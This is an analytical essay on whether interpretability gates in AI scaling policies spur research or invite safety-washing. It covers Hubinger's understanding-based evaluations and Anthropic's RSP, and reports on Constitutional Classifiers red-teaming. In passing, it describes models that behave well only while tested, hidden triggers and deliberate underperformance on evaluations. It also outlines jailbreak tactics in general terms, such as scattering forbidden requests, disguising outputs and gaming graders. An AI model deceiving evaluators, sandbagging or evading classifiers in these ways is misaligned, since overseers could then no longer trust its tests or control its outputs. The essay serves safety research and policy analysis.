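# Interpretability gates on AI scaling: research incentive or invitation to safety-washing?

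## What is an interpretability gate, and what counts as safety-washing?

An interpretability gate is a rule that lets an AI developer train or release a more capable model only after it has shown that it understands, to a stated degree, what happens inside its models. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, rather than from its inputs and outputs alone. Supporters of gates expect the threat of a halt to push money and people into that research. Critics expect that a company that stands to make billions of dollars by passing the gate will be convinced by weak evidence, and they call the result safety-washing. No developer appears to operate such a gate in full, so the evidence on who is right is indirect. It comes from developers' incentives, other strict safety rules, and what AI companies have said and done when close to their own limits.

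### Why nobody can read a model's reasoning off its weights

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by starting with random values and repeatedly adjusting them to make the output score slightly better. Nothing in this process favours an arrangement that a person could understand.

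If a bank's ordinary software turns down a loan, an engineer can search the code for the rule responsible. A developer can open an AI model's weights just as easily, and can record every multiplication the model performs, but will find no line that amounts to "refuse if the applicant has missed two payments". The computation behind one answer is spread over a great many weights, which are also used in unrelated computations. Many recent models write out their steps before they answer, but that text is also an output and can leave out what determined the answer.

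Interpretability researchers try to find out which patterns inside a model represent which ideas, how those patterns combine to produce an answer, and whether changing one of them changes the model's behaviour as their explanation predicts. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that takes the computation apart piece by piece. This research could help with safety by showing why a model behaved well. For example, two models might refuse to help with a poison in exactly the same words, one because training gave it a stable aversion to harm and the other because it detected signs of a test.

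### The four parts of a gate

A gate needs a trigger (the capability level at which it starts to apply), an evidence standard (what the developer must show), a judge (who decides whether the developer has met the standard) and a consequence (what the developer may not do until the judge decides the standard is met).

A hypothetical company called Larch has a gate that applies once a model can complete, without help, half of twenty sabotage exercises in a copy of Larch's own code base. The evidence standard is a blind test. One team trains a secret goal into each of ten copies of the model, and the interpretability team must identify the goal in at least nine, using only the copies' internals. The interpretability team must then search the real model with the same tools. Three outside researchers with full access to the weights act as judge. Larch may not release the model or start training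 a larger one until they sign off.

In March the model completes eleven exercises, so the gate applies. Because the interpretability team identifies only six of the ten secret goals, the outside researchers refuse to sign, and the computers Larch has rented for its next training run sit idle. Larch moves forty engineers onto the problem. In August the team identifies nine, searches the real model and finds no hidden goal, and the researchers sign. Supporters have this sequence in mind, but the dispute is over what else Larch might have done in March.

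The closest real equivalent to Larch's rule is a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the testing organisation METR, defines an RSP as a policy that sets out what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve. Scaling means training or deploying more capable models, usually with more computing power. METR expected from the start that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately.

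In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an RSP built on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). A model's capabilities determine its level, and the level determines the safeguards it needs. A system that only plays chess is at ASL-1 and needs none. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-3 would begin when a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous capabilities, and it required security that would make theft of the weights unlikely by anyone other than a state. Anthropic promised to run tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods, and to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could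 handle. It left ASL-4 undefined but included a tentative sketch that mentioned interpretability.

An RSP already has a trigger and a consequence, so it would become an interpretability gate if its evidence standard demanded understanding of the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) does not require this. The company plans alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" for systems that could automate AI research, but it sets no result that the interpretability work has to reach. The chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe safeguards it already maintains. For future models, it found lists of required controls too rigid and prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make.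 According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Hubinger's case for testing the developer

*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Evan Hubinger, March 2023) argued that a gate should require developers to understand a model rather than just test how it behaves. OpenAI had recently described its tests of GPT-4 in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. The tests included an outside check on whether the model could copy itself and keep running without human help. Hubinger liked such tests as a measure of what a model can do, but distrusted them as a measure of what it would try to do.

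He made that distinction more precise a few months later, in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). A capabilities evaluation tests whether a model could do a task if it tried, while an alignment evaluation tests under what circumstances it would try. If testers suspect that a model is hiding an ability, they can train it on the task, and because training penalises failure, the model should usually reveal the ability. This doesn't work for alignment, because a model that behaves well only to pass already gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct.

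More realistic tests do not close the gap either. Hubinger borrows an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has publicly factored it. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but the testers have no way to find them, so they can never create the situation in which the model would misbehave.

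Hubinger therefore proposed understanding-based evaluations, which would test how well a developer understands what sort of model it got and why it got it. He wanted to keep behavioural tests as well and use their results to decide how much understanding to require, with more capable models requiring more. He worried that if behavioural testing by outside auditors became the accepted meaning of "safe" first, it could become nearly impossible to get companies to work on deception at all. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), he made understanding the "final hard gate" for models that might be capable of a takeover, and predicted that blocked developers would move resources into interpretability. He disclosed there that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its RSP.

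The proposal had a hole in the middle, and Hubinger was open about it. He called it "very unclear" what proving that you understand your model would even look like. His July post gives, for each kind of evaluation, the key assumption on which its reliability rests; for understanding-based evaluation the entry is "???". In the March post he went through the available candidates and found all of them wanting:

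- In causal scrubbing, researchers state which parts of a model matter for some behaviour, scramble the rest, and check that the behaviour survives. An explanation which declares the whole model relevant leaves nothing to scramble, and passes.
- Auditing games ask investigators to tell apart models with known differences. They grade the tools, and not anyone's grasp of a particular model.
- A developer could be asked to predict how its model will behave in new situations. It could do that by training a similar model and watching it, and learn nothing about why.

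Larch's blind test is an auditing game. Finding nine out of ten goals would show that Larch's tools can find the kind of goals its own staff planted. That is useful, but it falls well short of showing that Larch understands the model it wants to release. A standard can therefore look strict without requiring what Hubinger was asking for.

Hubinger also did not want to tie the standard to mechanistic interpretability. He thought it should be one route among several, because the best methods may change and a neutral standard would be more widely accepted. The standard should require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and he was not sure that anyone had yet understood any model that well. In a comment, he suggested a weaker fallback in which companies might have to explain each failure after it happened, which helps only while failures remain recoverable. When challenged that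 his October plan assumed a solution to an unsolved problem, he conceded that his sketch does not work without one, but answered that every success story currently has to assume something similar. That is a fair defence of the plan as a research goal, but the plan is much harder to defend as a rule to enforce on a company next year, because the company can choose its own standard of proof if nobody can say what proof looks like.

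### What the word "safety-washing" accuses people of

Safety-washing means presenting work or evidence as making AI safer to a degree that it does not support. Adam Scholl proposed the word in *Safetywashing* (2022), modelling it on greenwashing, where companies present themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. His example was a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which by his account costs little to maintain and has featured in many millions of dollars' worth of television advertising. He argued that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, people would have more reason to dress up their projects as alignment work. Scholl may not have been the first to use the term. One commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018, and Vaintrob began drafting *Beware safety-washing* (2023) before seeing Scholl's post.

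A reader commenting on Vaintrob's post pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed measure of AI safety, so it is much harder to say objectively that a company is handling safety badly.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) offered a partial measure by testing whether benchmarks presented as safety tests measure something other than general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on twelve ordinary capability benchmarks. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of the twelve results that varies most across models, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to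 measure alignment with human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. By comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. A company could therefore report progress on "alignment" just by training a bigger model.

Neither benchmark concerns interpretability, and Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not by itself make a benchmark good. The method still applies to gates. If models can meet an evidence standard just by getting larger, without any advance in understanding, the standard will not hold any developer back.

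Alignment researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about whether calling something "safety-washing" accuses anyone of lying. Some reserve the word for companies that advertise safety for the sake of public relations, and hear it as an attack on colleagues who sincerely care and may just be mistaken. Others reply that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming, and that money and reputation influence what people find persuasive long before anyone decides to deceive. Scholl's original post is closer to the second view. He supposed that some of the hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels come from people who earnestly care, and that their net effect is mildly good. The wider sense, which doesn't require intent to deceive, is more useful for judging a gate. A gate that opens on bad evidence has failed whether or not the people who presented the evidence believed it, and outsiders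 can compare a claim with its evidence far more easily than they can establish a motive.

### Four ways through the gate, and their honest counterparts

Suppose that Larch, in March, does not want to wait. It has six goals out of ten, and four ways of getting through anyway:

- It can overstate the result, by announcing that its interpretability team searched the model and found no hidden goals, without mentioning the four it missed in the blind test.
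- It can accept a low evidence standard, by planting goals that are easier to find or by appointing judges who think six is plenty.
- It can deny that the model reached the trigger. Two of the eleven exercises resembled material in the training data, say, so the true count is nine.
- It can rewrite the rule, so that the blind test becomes an aspiration and no longer a condition.

Overstatement can be an innocent mistake, but it is never an honest revision and should be corrected. The other three are harder to judge because each can have a legitimate reason. The four missed goals may have been harmless. Two exercises may have leaked into the training data. A blind test may measure the wrong thing, as it partly would if Hubinger's argument about auditing games is right.

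Anthropic's first RSP allowed for this. If a test showed that a model had reached a threshold and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been "overly conservative". If so, and if it could confirm that the model was not close to the dangerous level, it would build new tests, update the policy and resume training. Any sensible rule needs a provision like this, since early tests of new dangers will often be wrong, but a company in a hurry could misuse it to keep training.

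Timing is the best clue to which of the two has happened. A developer gives outsiders something to check if it fixes its standard before seeing the result and, when it changes the test, publishes the old score next to the new one. It also helps if the person who approves the change gains nothing from the release. A developer that doubts its own verdict can still do the extra work. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. The report does not prove that the determination was right, but it suggests that Anthropic was not just trying to avoid the question.

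When a company rewrites a rule, its stated reason matters most. If it cites lower risk ("this capability turns out to be less dangerous than we thought"), others can debate that claim on its merits, but if it cites difficulty ("we could not meet the target"), it admits that the rule had begun to constrain it. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its published safety goals, which it says it will strive not to weaken simply because it cannot achieve them.

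Even a reason based on risk may not settle whether a change to a threshold is safety-washing. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research so that it would not count as crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up progress but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The company said that in such a case the trend might well continue rather than accelerate. Anyone can contest that argument, but to tell whether the change was also convenient, an outsider would have to know how close Anthropic's models were to the old threshold when the company made the change.

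## Why would a gate pay for research, and why might it pay for weak evidence instead?

Larch moved forty engineers onto interpretability because its gate had closed and it wanted to get through. Hubinger's case for gates depends on real companies doing the same, and his *RSPs are pauses done right* describes how that might happen. In its scenario, AI companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities and to resume only after meeting certain safety targets. While models are weak, the companies can rely almost entirely on capability tests, since a model that is unable to take over doesn't need to be shown to have good intentions. They admit in their policies that they don't yet know what would show a more dangerous model to be safe. Governments then turn the promises into law. Researchers work out how to test whether a developer understands its model, and governments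 require developers to pass that test before scaling any model that might be capable of a takeover. A company at this stage must stop scaling unless it has solved mechanistic interpretability well enough to pass, "forcing a reroute of resources from scaling to interpretability".

Hubinger described this as one way things could go well, and said he did not expect it to happen by default. Without the politics, the argument is that developers want to scale but can't pass the gate until they understand their models, so they spend money on interpretability that they would have spent on scaling. His critics agree that developers want to scale, but think this same desire will prevent the rest of the argument from working.

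### Why a closed gate is expensive

Developers want to scale partly for revenue and partly to keep up with rivals. When Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026, its main justification, according to GovAI, was that if it slowed down to put safeguards in place while others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. On that reasoning, the harm a halt does to a developer depends on who else has halted. If only Larch has a gate, it loses customers, staff and its place in the field with every month it waits. If every developer has the same gate, Larch loses revenue but little ground, and developers have a reason to race on interpretability, because the first to pass the gate can scale alone for a while.

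Hubinger saw it as an advantage of RSPs that their strictest conditions apply only to future models. He argued that companies and governments give up potential future value much more readily than value they already have, so it is easier to get them to commit now. He is probably right about that, but the same reasoning weakens the case that gates encourage investment in research. A company that is barely concerned about a halt three years away also has little reason to hire interpretability researchers today to prepare for it. If it feels pressure only when the gate stops it from scaling, it will need results within months, and new research is a slow way to get them.

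### Whether a voluntary gate would hold

The most damaging reply to *RSPs are pauses done right* came on the day Hubinger posted it, from a user called aaguirre, presumably Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Earlier in 2023, the institute had published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Aguirre wrote that a company which decides for itself when its pause can end still faces "the exact same competitive pressures" that make it want to scale in the first place. Those pressures discourage it from pausing and, once it has paused, encourage it to resume as quickly as possible.

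If developers want to scale badly enough to pay for interpretability, they also want it badly enough to reconsider the rule, and a company that wrote its own rule can do so at any time. A voluntary policy is also a public promise, which is embarrassing to break. But the company will probably keep that promise only while the embarrassment would harm it more than the delay, and the delay does more harm each time a rival releases something.

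Aguirre wanted outside bodies to control the gate, so that a developer would have to show them that scaling is safe before going ahead. He also objected to assuming that a pause would be temporary. If it turns out that nobody knows how to make the next generation of systems safe, or that it is impossible, he thought nobody should build them.

Scholl, who had proposed the word "safetywashing" the year before, joined in by citing an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a responsible scaling plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Scholl took this as a sign that Amodei liked RSPs partly because they constrain scaling so little. The remark is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because a well-aimed safety rule should leave harmless work alone, and Hubinger presented the same property as a virtue. The remark matters more because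 Amodei, as chief executive, helps to judge whether Anthropic's own risk assessments are adequate.

A gate can also fail by never closing. Hubinger had written that RSPs take effect when models have dangerous capabilities. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* pointed out that they take effect only when a developer detects those capabilities and realises they are dangerous, and that the developer can fail to do either. David Krueger, an AI researcher, disputed Hubinger's claim that careful engineering makes capability tests reliable. People keep finding new ways to get more out of an existing model, such as having it reason step by step, and a model connected to other software may do things that a test of the model alone would not reveal.

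Hubinger granted that he had probably put the claim too strongly, but thought the problem was manageable, partly because step-by-step reasoning did not help much on most tasks. That reason is much weaker now, because since late 2024 the leading developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, with large gains in mathematics and programming. His better argument was that a developer can keep its largest model mostly in-house, or share it with a few partners whose software the developer can also test.

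Triggers can fail because of incentives as well as honest mistakes. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave another reason for its 2026 rewrite, saying the old policy had created an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Declaring it would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is Aguirre's pressure at an earlier stage, described by a company that was under it. Harsher consequences at a gate can therefore make its trigger less reliable.

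### Whether only understanding would open it

The weakest part of the investment argument is the claim that a developer could pass the gate only by understanding its model. Hubinger had deliberately left the test unspecified, and several replies discussed what it would end up being. One commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* expected pressure for results to fill the gap with "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself", because pretending to know is easier than standing firm and admitting ignorance. Each apparent success would then lead to more demands for concrete measurements, which would make everyone overestimate how much the field knows.

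In another reply, a commenter asked companies to define their future safety levels immediately. A company that waits to define ASL-4 until its models are close to it, the commenter argued, seems to be picking the strongest standard it can meet while it keeps scaling, rather than one that is clearly sufficient. The commenter saw the same problem in Hubinger's wish that governments mandate understanding-based evaluations "once we have" solid ones. Safety may require such a test whether or not one exists, the commenter argued, and companies need to stop if the best available techniques are inadequate.

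Hubinger answered that any test of understanding written at the time would probably be "too game-able to actually be workable". He distinguished solving interpretability from knowing how to tell whether someone has solved it. Governments could write the gate before anyone has solved interpretability, but only once someone knows how to recognise a solution.

Both fears seem justified. A test written in 2023 would probably have rewarded whichever tools researchers had at the time. A test written while a finished model awaits release will tend to require what that model's developer can manage. Much therefore depends on what the blank means until a test is written. If no developer may scale past the trigger until outsiders have accepted a test, the gate is strict from the first day, and developers have a strong incentive to help invent a good test. If the blank means "to be decided", nothing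 stops a developer that reaches the trigger. Hubinger's story ends with companies unable to scale until they have solved interpretability, which suggests the strict reading, but it includes no rule for what happens if researchers haven't found the test by then.

One reply suggested that an RSP could name the judges instead of the test. The policy would state what the test is meant to achieve, and a proposed test would count once, say, two of three named researchers agreed that it met the bar. The reply suggested Krueger, Wei Dai and Abram Demski. The advantage is that a company commits itself before it knows what the judges will accept. Another suggestion was to offer companies terms like these and see who would sign. If no company will accept any criterion that it doesn't already strongly expect to meet, the commenter wrote, then RSPs are "a means to avoid pausing". That conclusion is a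 little too harsh, because a company could refuse a particular judge out of doubt about that person's judgement, though it would be harder to excuse a company that refused every judge it could not predict.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it would never try to do harm, or because it could not succeed if it tried. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did not expect theory or interpretability to establish that a model would never try, even after several more doublings of total research effort. The researcher thought developers were much closer to showing that systems around human level could not succeed, but that such "control" arguments were unlikely to work for very superhuman ones. So if a gate requires evidence of safety in general, a developer in a hurry may legitimately fund control research. This misleads nobody and may well make the public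 safer, but little of the money goes to interpretability.

### Where the money would go

If the gate holds and does require understanding, developers will spend on whatever the test measures. The commenter who feared the appearance of understanding had watched something similar happen in neuroscience. Researchers there can reliably measure reaction times and the brain's electrical activity, so they record both while changing the number of green blocks on a screen, and call the relationship a kind of attention. The commenter wrote that if you ask these researchers over a beer what attention is, they will often confess that they basically have no idea. The work continues because it produces numbers that researchers can put in a grant application.

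Larch's engineers would be in the same position. With a deadline approaching, they would do whatever raised their score in the blind test. Suppose that planting a secret goal leaves a faint trace in a model's weights that a naturally acquired goal would not. A tool that detects the trace could take Larch from six goals to nine without anybody learning how to find naturally acquired goals, which are the ones that matter. The engineers might not notice, because they would see only that the tool works. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, made a related complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts".

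The comparison with neuroscience is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Researchers can copy an AI model, change any part of its computation and run it again as often as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. False progress in interpretability should therefore be easier to expose, if someone outside the company has access and a reason to look.

### Hubinger's reliance on governments

Hubinger agreed with more of this criticism than you would expect from his title. A commenter warned that companies might reinterpret the rules at the decisive moment, and that regulators might back them for doing "everything practical". Hubinger called this a serious concern and said it was part of why he was writing. He wanted more public pressure on RSPs, particularly for companies to commit to capability tests that include training the model on the task, to give evidence that nobody would deliberately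 underperform on them (by using an outside auditor, for instance), and to leave an explicit gap for the test of understanding.

He relied above all on governments. In *RSPs are pauses done right* he argued that voluntary commitments are historically one of the best ways to shape regulation, because governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies have committed to a standard and the other 20% are moving ahead recklessly. Early successes would also give advocates political influence they could use to ask for more. He was open to a full stop, and thought the best way to get one was to write RSPs with conditions that are essentially impossible to meet.

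One commenter agreed that the obvious step for a government was to make the remaining 20% comply, but doubted that this would solve the problem. If the 80% have adopted an inadequate standard, a government that copies it makes an inadequate standard compulsory. The commenter worried most about an RSP that looks adequate to governments but isn't, which would be much worse than one that everybody can see is inadequate. Another reader feared that the public discussion would give policymakers too favourable an impression of RSPs, and that they wouldn't realise how much the companies had left to work out later. On that view, safety-washing can begin before any gate exists, because the promise of a gate already reassures people.

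Another reply proposed that each company publish two policies, one it would follow alone and a stricter one it would follow if its competitors agreed to do the same. The difference between them would show how much caution the company was giving up because of competition. Hubinger, who noted that he was not a lawyer, thought antitrust law ruled out such agreements unless the White House created an exemption for AI safety. If he is right, companies cannot easily solve the problem among themselves, which strengthens the case for a government mandate.

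A reviewer who revisited the post in early 2025 thought the plan looked worse by then. The reviewer saw no likely way for 80% of companies to have a reasonable RSP if powerful AI came soon, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet added its ASL-4 requirements. The political climate also made durable regulation of American companies doubtful. The reviewer thought the claim "Voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, but that the same claim about RSPs backed by international regulation might be roughly right. Hubinger objected that he had emphasised regulation about as strongly as he could, since his plan already included government action as a step.

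The investment argument is therefore mainly an argument for a law. None of the laws that have since drawn on companies' frameworks appears to require developers to show that they understand their models. A law that did would answer Aguirre's objection better than a company policy can, because a regulator doesn't lose customers while a developer waits. But the test would still be missing, and the regulator would have to decide what counts as understanding, probably with help from the companies that know the models best.

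### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has reached its gate, and every month of delay costs it $0.5bn. If it pays for no extra interpretability research and waits for the field to advance, it will pass in 24 months. If it spends $1bn on research, it will pass in 12.

Under a firm gate, waiting costs 24 × $0.5bn = $12bn. Research costs $1bn + 12 × $0.5bn = $7bn, so the developer saves $5bn by doing it. This illustrates Hubinger's argument that a firm gate can make research worthwhile even if no one at the developer cares about safety.

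Now suppose that the gate might not last, because the company could rewrite its policy or a new government could repeal the law. Call the probability that it holds *p*. To keep things simple, the developer has to commit the $1bn before it finds out, and if the gate falls, it falls at once and there is no delay. Research then has an expected cost of 1 + 6*p* (in billions of dollars) and waiting has an expected cost of 12*p*. Research is cheaper when

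1 + 6*p* < 12*p*, which means *p* > 1/6.

Even a gate that may not hold can make real research worthwhile. If the developer thinks there is only a one in five chance that the gate will hold, research still has the lower expected cost, at $2.2bn against $2.4bn. But the developer can also spend money to make the gate less likely to hold. If lobbying could reduce that chance, *p*, from 1 to 0.5, the expected cost of the research route would fall from $7bn to $4bn, so the developer would gain from any lobbying campaign that cost less than $3bn.

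So far the developer can pass only by doing the research. Give it another option under a firm gate: for $0.05bn it can assemble a package of selected demonstrations, such as a few attractive case studies in which its tools worked, with the failures left out. The package has a probability *q* of satisfying the judge immediately. If the judge rejects it, the developer has to do the research after all, at the full $7bn. The expected cost of trying the package first is

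0.05 + (1 − *q*) × 7.

That is less than $7bn whenever *q* is greater than 0.05/7, or about 0.7%. Even a developer that thinks its judge is almost impossible to fool should submit the package, because a rejection costs only its price. The 0.7% threshold depends on an instant verdict. If the judge took a month, and the research stood still in the meantime, the package would be worth submitting only if *q* were above about 8%.

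If a rejected package also carries a penalty *F*, the expected cost of trying rises to 0.05 + (1 − *q*) × (7 + *F*). At *q* = 0.3, that exceeds $7bn only when *F* is above about $2.9bn, equivalent to almost six extra months of delay. The table shows the penalty needed at other values of *q* and when delay costs twice as much.

| Chance that weak evidence passes (*q*) | Penalty needed if delay costs $0.5bn a month | Penalty needed if delay costs $1bn a month |
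|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.7bn | $1.4bn |
| 30% | $2.9bn | $5.5bn |
| 50% | $6.9bn | $12.9bn |
| 90% | $62.5bn | $116.5bn |

Supporters and critics of gates both tend to argue from how expensive a halt would be, but the example suggests that this can't settle their dispute, because a more expensive delay makes the developer keener to get through by any route. When the cost of delay doubles, the saving from research rises from $5bn to $11bn, but the penalty needed to deter the package nearly doubles too. The developer's choice of route depends on whether the gate will hold (*p*), whether the judge will accept weak evidence (*q*) and what happens to a developer whose evidence fails. The people who design a gate can influence all three.

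A gate that sometimes accepts weak evidence usually still produces more interpretability research than no gate would, if the developer would otherwise have done none. At *q* = 0.3 with no penalty, the developer tries the package, fails 70% of the time and then pays for the research. The harm comes in the other 30% of cases, when the developer releases a model it doesn't understand and can tell the public that the model passed.

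### What the arithmetic leaves out

The developer in the example cares only about money and always knows when its own evidence is weak. Real companies differ on both counts, mostly in ways that favour honest research.

Many people who work on safety at AI companies took the job because they worry about the technology. They may refuse to assemble a misleading package of evidence, or may tell outsiders about the failures it leaves out. Some would do the research without any gate. One employee, Hubinger, publicly asked for more outside pressure on the kind of policy his employer had just adopted.

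Reputation works like the penalty *F*, since a company caught selecting only favorable evidence loses credibility with regulators, customers and the researchers it hopes to hire. It deters companies only when outsiders can tell that the evidence was selected. Without an agreed test, a company whose evidence is rejected can usually present the rejection as a disagreement about methods.

A dangerous model could also hurt its developer. A catastrophe could harm the developer's staff along with everyone else, and the company could face lawsuits or lose its business. We can add this to the example as an expected loss in the cases where weak evidence passes. At *q* = 0.3 and with no penalty, the developer will give up the package only if it expects to lose more than about $6.8bn from releasing the model without having done the research, such as a 10% chance of losing $68bn. A company that took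 a catastrophe seriously might well expect to lose that much. But it would count only its own losses, and a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

Honest self-deception has the opposite effect. A team that has spent a year on its tools may sincerely believe that six goals out of ten is convincing, particularly with a finished model waiting. In the example, it would therefore put *q* at 90%, whatever the true chance is, and only a penalty of $62.5bn would make it hesitate. A fine that would stop a cynical developer, who knows the package is weak and puts its chances at 10%, would hardly affect this team.

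## Have strict requirements produced real safety work before?

Companies have faced demanding safety requirements before, though none that made them prove they understood a model. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is the closest precedent, because it set conditions on an AI developer's own releases. The 1970 US limits on car exhaust are less closely related, but they have a record of more than fifty years, including a good deal of cheating.

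### What ASL-3 asked for

By May 2025 Anthropic's RSP contained two detailed ASL-3 standards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The deployment standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that ability. The security standard required it to be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal the model's weights.

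Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives seven criteria for the deployment standard. Among other things, the company had to map how someone could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, and show that it would find and repair breaches quickly. It also had to show through red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the defences, that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help towards a catastrophe. A footnote left open how many hours the attackers should have and what result would count as a failure.

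Anthropic switched on these protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it did. Some outside testers also told the company that Opus 4 behaved differently from any model they had tried.

### How the classifiers work and how well they held up

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get round the training. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. A novice building a weapon would need help with dozens of steps over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only once would not be enough. When Anthropic made its ASL-3 commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak.

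*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's answer, which the researchers say they developed as part of its RSP commitments. The classifiers are separate language models that read the conversation and block dangerous content. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow (explaining school chemistry) and what to forbid (acquiring restricted chemicals). They had a model generate examples of both kinds, disguised many of them with translations and known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. One classifier reads the user's request. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished.

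To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 a time. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so it was unusable as a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but the human attackers had not had a chance to target it.

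The most successful attackers had mainly found ways to beat the grading. An automatic grader awarded points for each expected detail, so attackers asked almost innocent questions or got the model to write answers long enough to accumulate points. Sharma and colleagues observed that attackers target the weakest component, which here seemed to be the evaluation. The researchers looked for this flaw because they wanted to know about it. Larch's engineers, with a deadline to meet, would have less reason to look for one in their blind test.

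The classifiers did less well in a public challenge. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of those people got answers to all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. So universal jailbreaks still existed, but finding one now took a skilled person about a working week.

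Anthropic released Opus 4 with a different system from the one these figures describe. Its classifiers were smaller, aimed at biological weapons and set to refuse less often, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. The evidence for the new system came largely from automated tests. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had previously extracted substantial detail, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. Anthropic's bounty hunters and testers still found several working jailbreaks, for which the company said it had effective fixes. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

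Anthropic's researchers kept attacking their own system after the launch. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two serious weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which checked answers without the questions, missed it. The researchers responded with a classifier that checks question and answer together, then found ways to run it with less computation. The table gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that attackers found in each version. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

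| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 |

The final version refused 0.05% of real traffic, and none of its attackers found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours. Cost and refusals clearly fell. Robustness probably improved too, but that is less certain because the counts are so small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version in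 the third row.

Much of the saving came from a linear probe, which uses the model's internals. As a model writes, it computes a large set of numbers for each word or word fragment. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the text seems. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds very little computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the separate classifier also made different mistakes, so they worked better together than either did alone.

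ASL-3 therefore helped produce a useful tool for looking inside a model, but the tool explains very little. A probe can detect a pattern that accompanies harmful text without showing how the model produces that text. Anthropic didn't need to know how, because meeting the standard depended only on whether dangerous answers reached users.

### Whether Anthropic would have done it anyway

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He is sure that Anthropic's models became more resistant to these jailbreaks than they would have been without something very much like the RSP. He says researchers chose to work on the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to.

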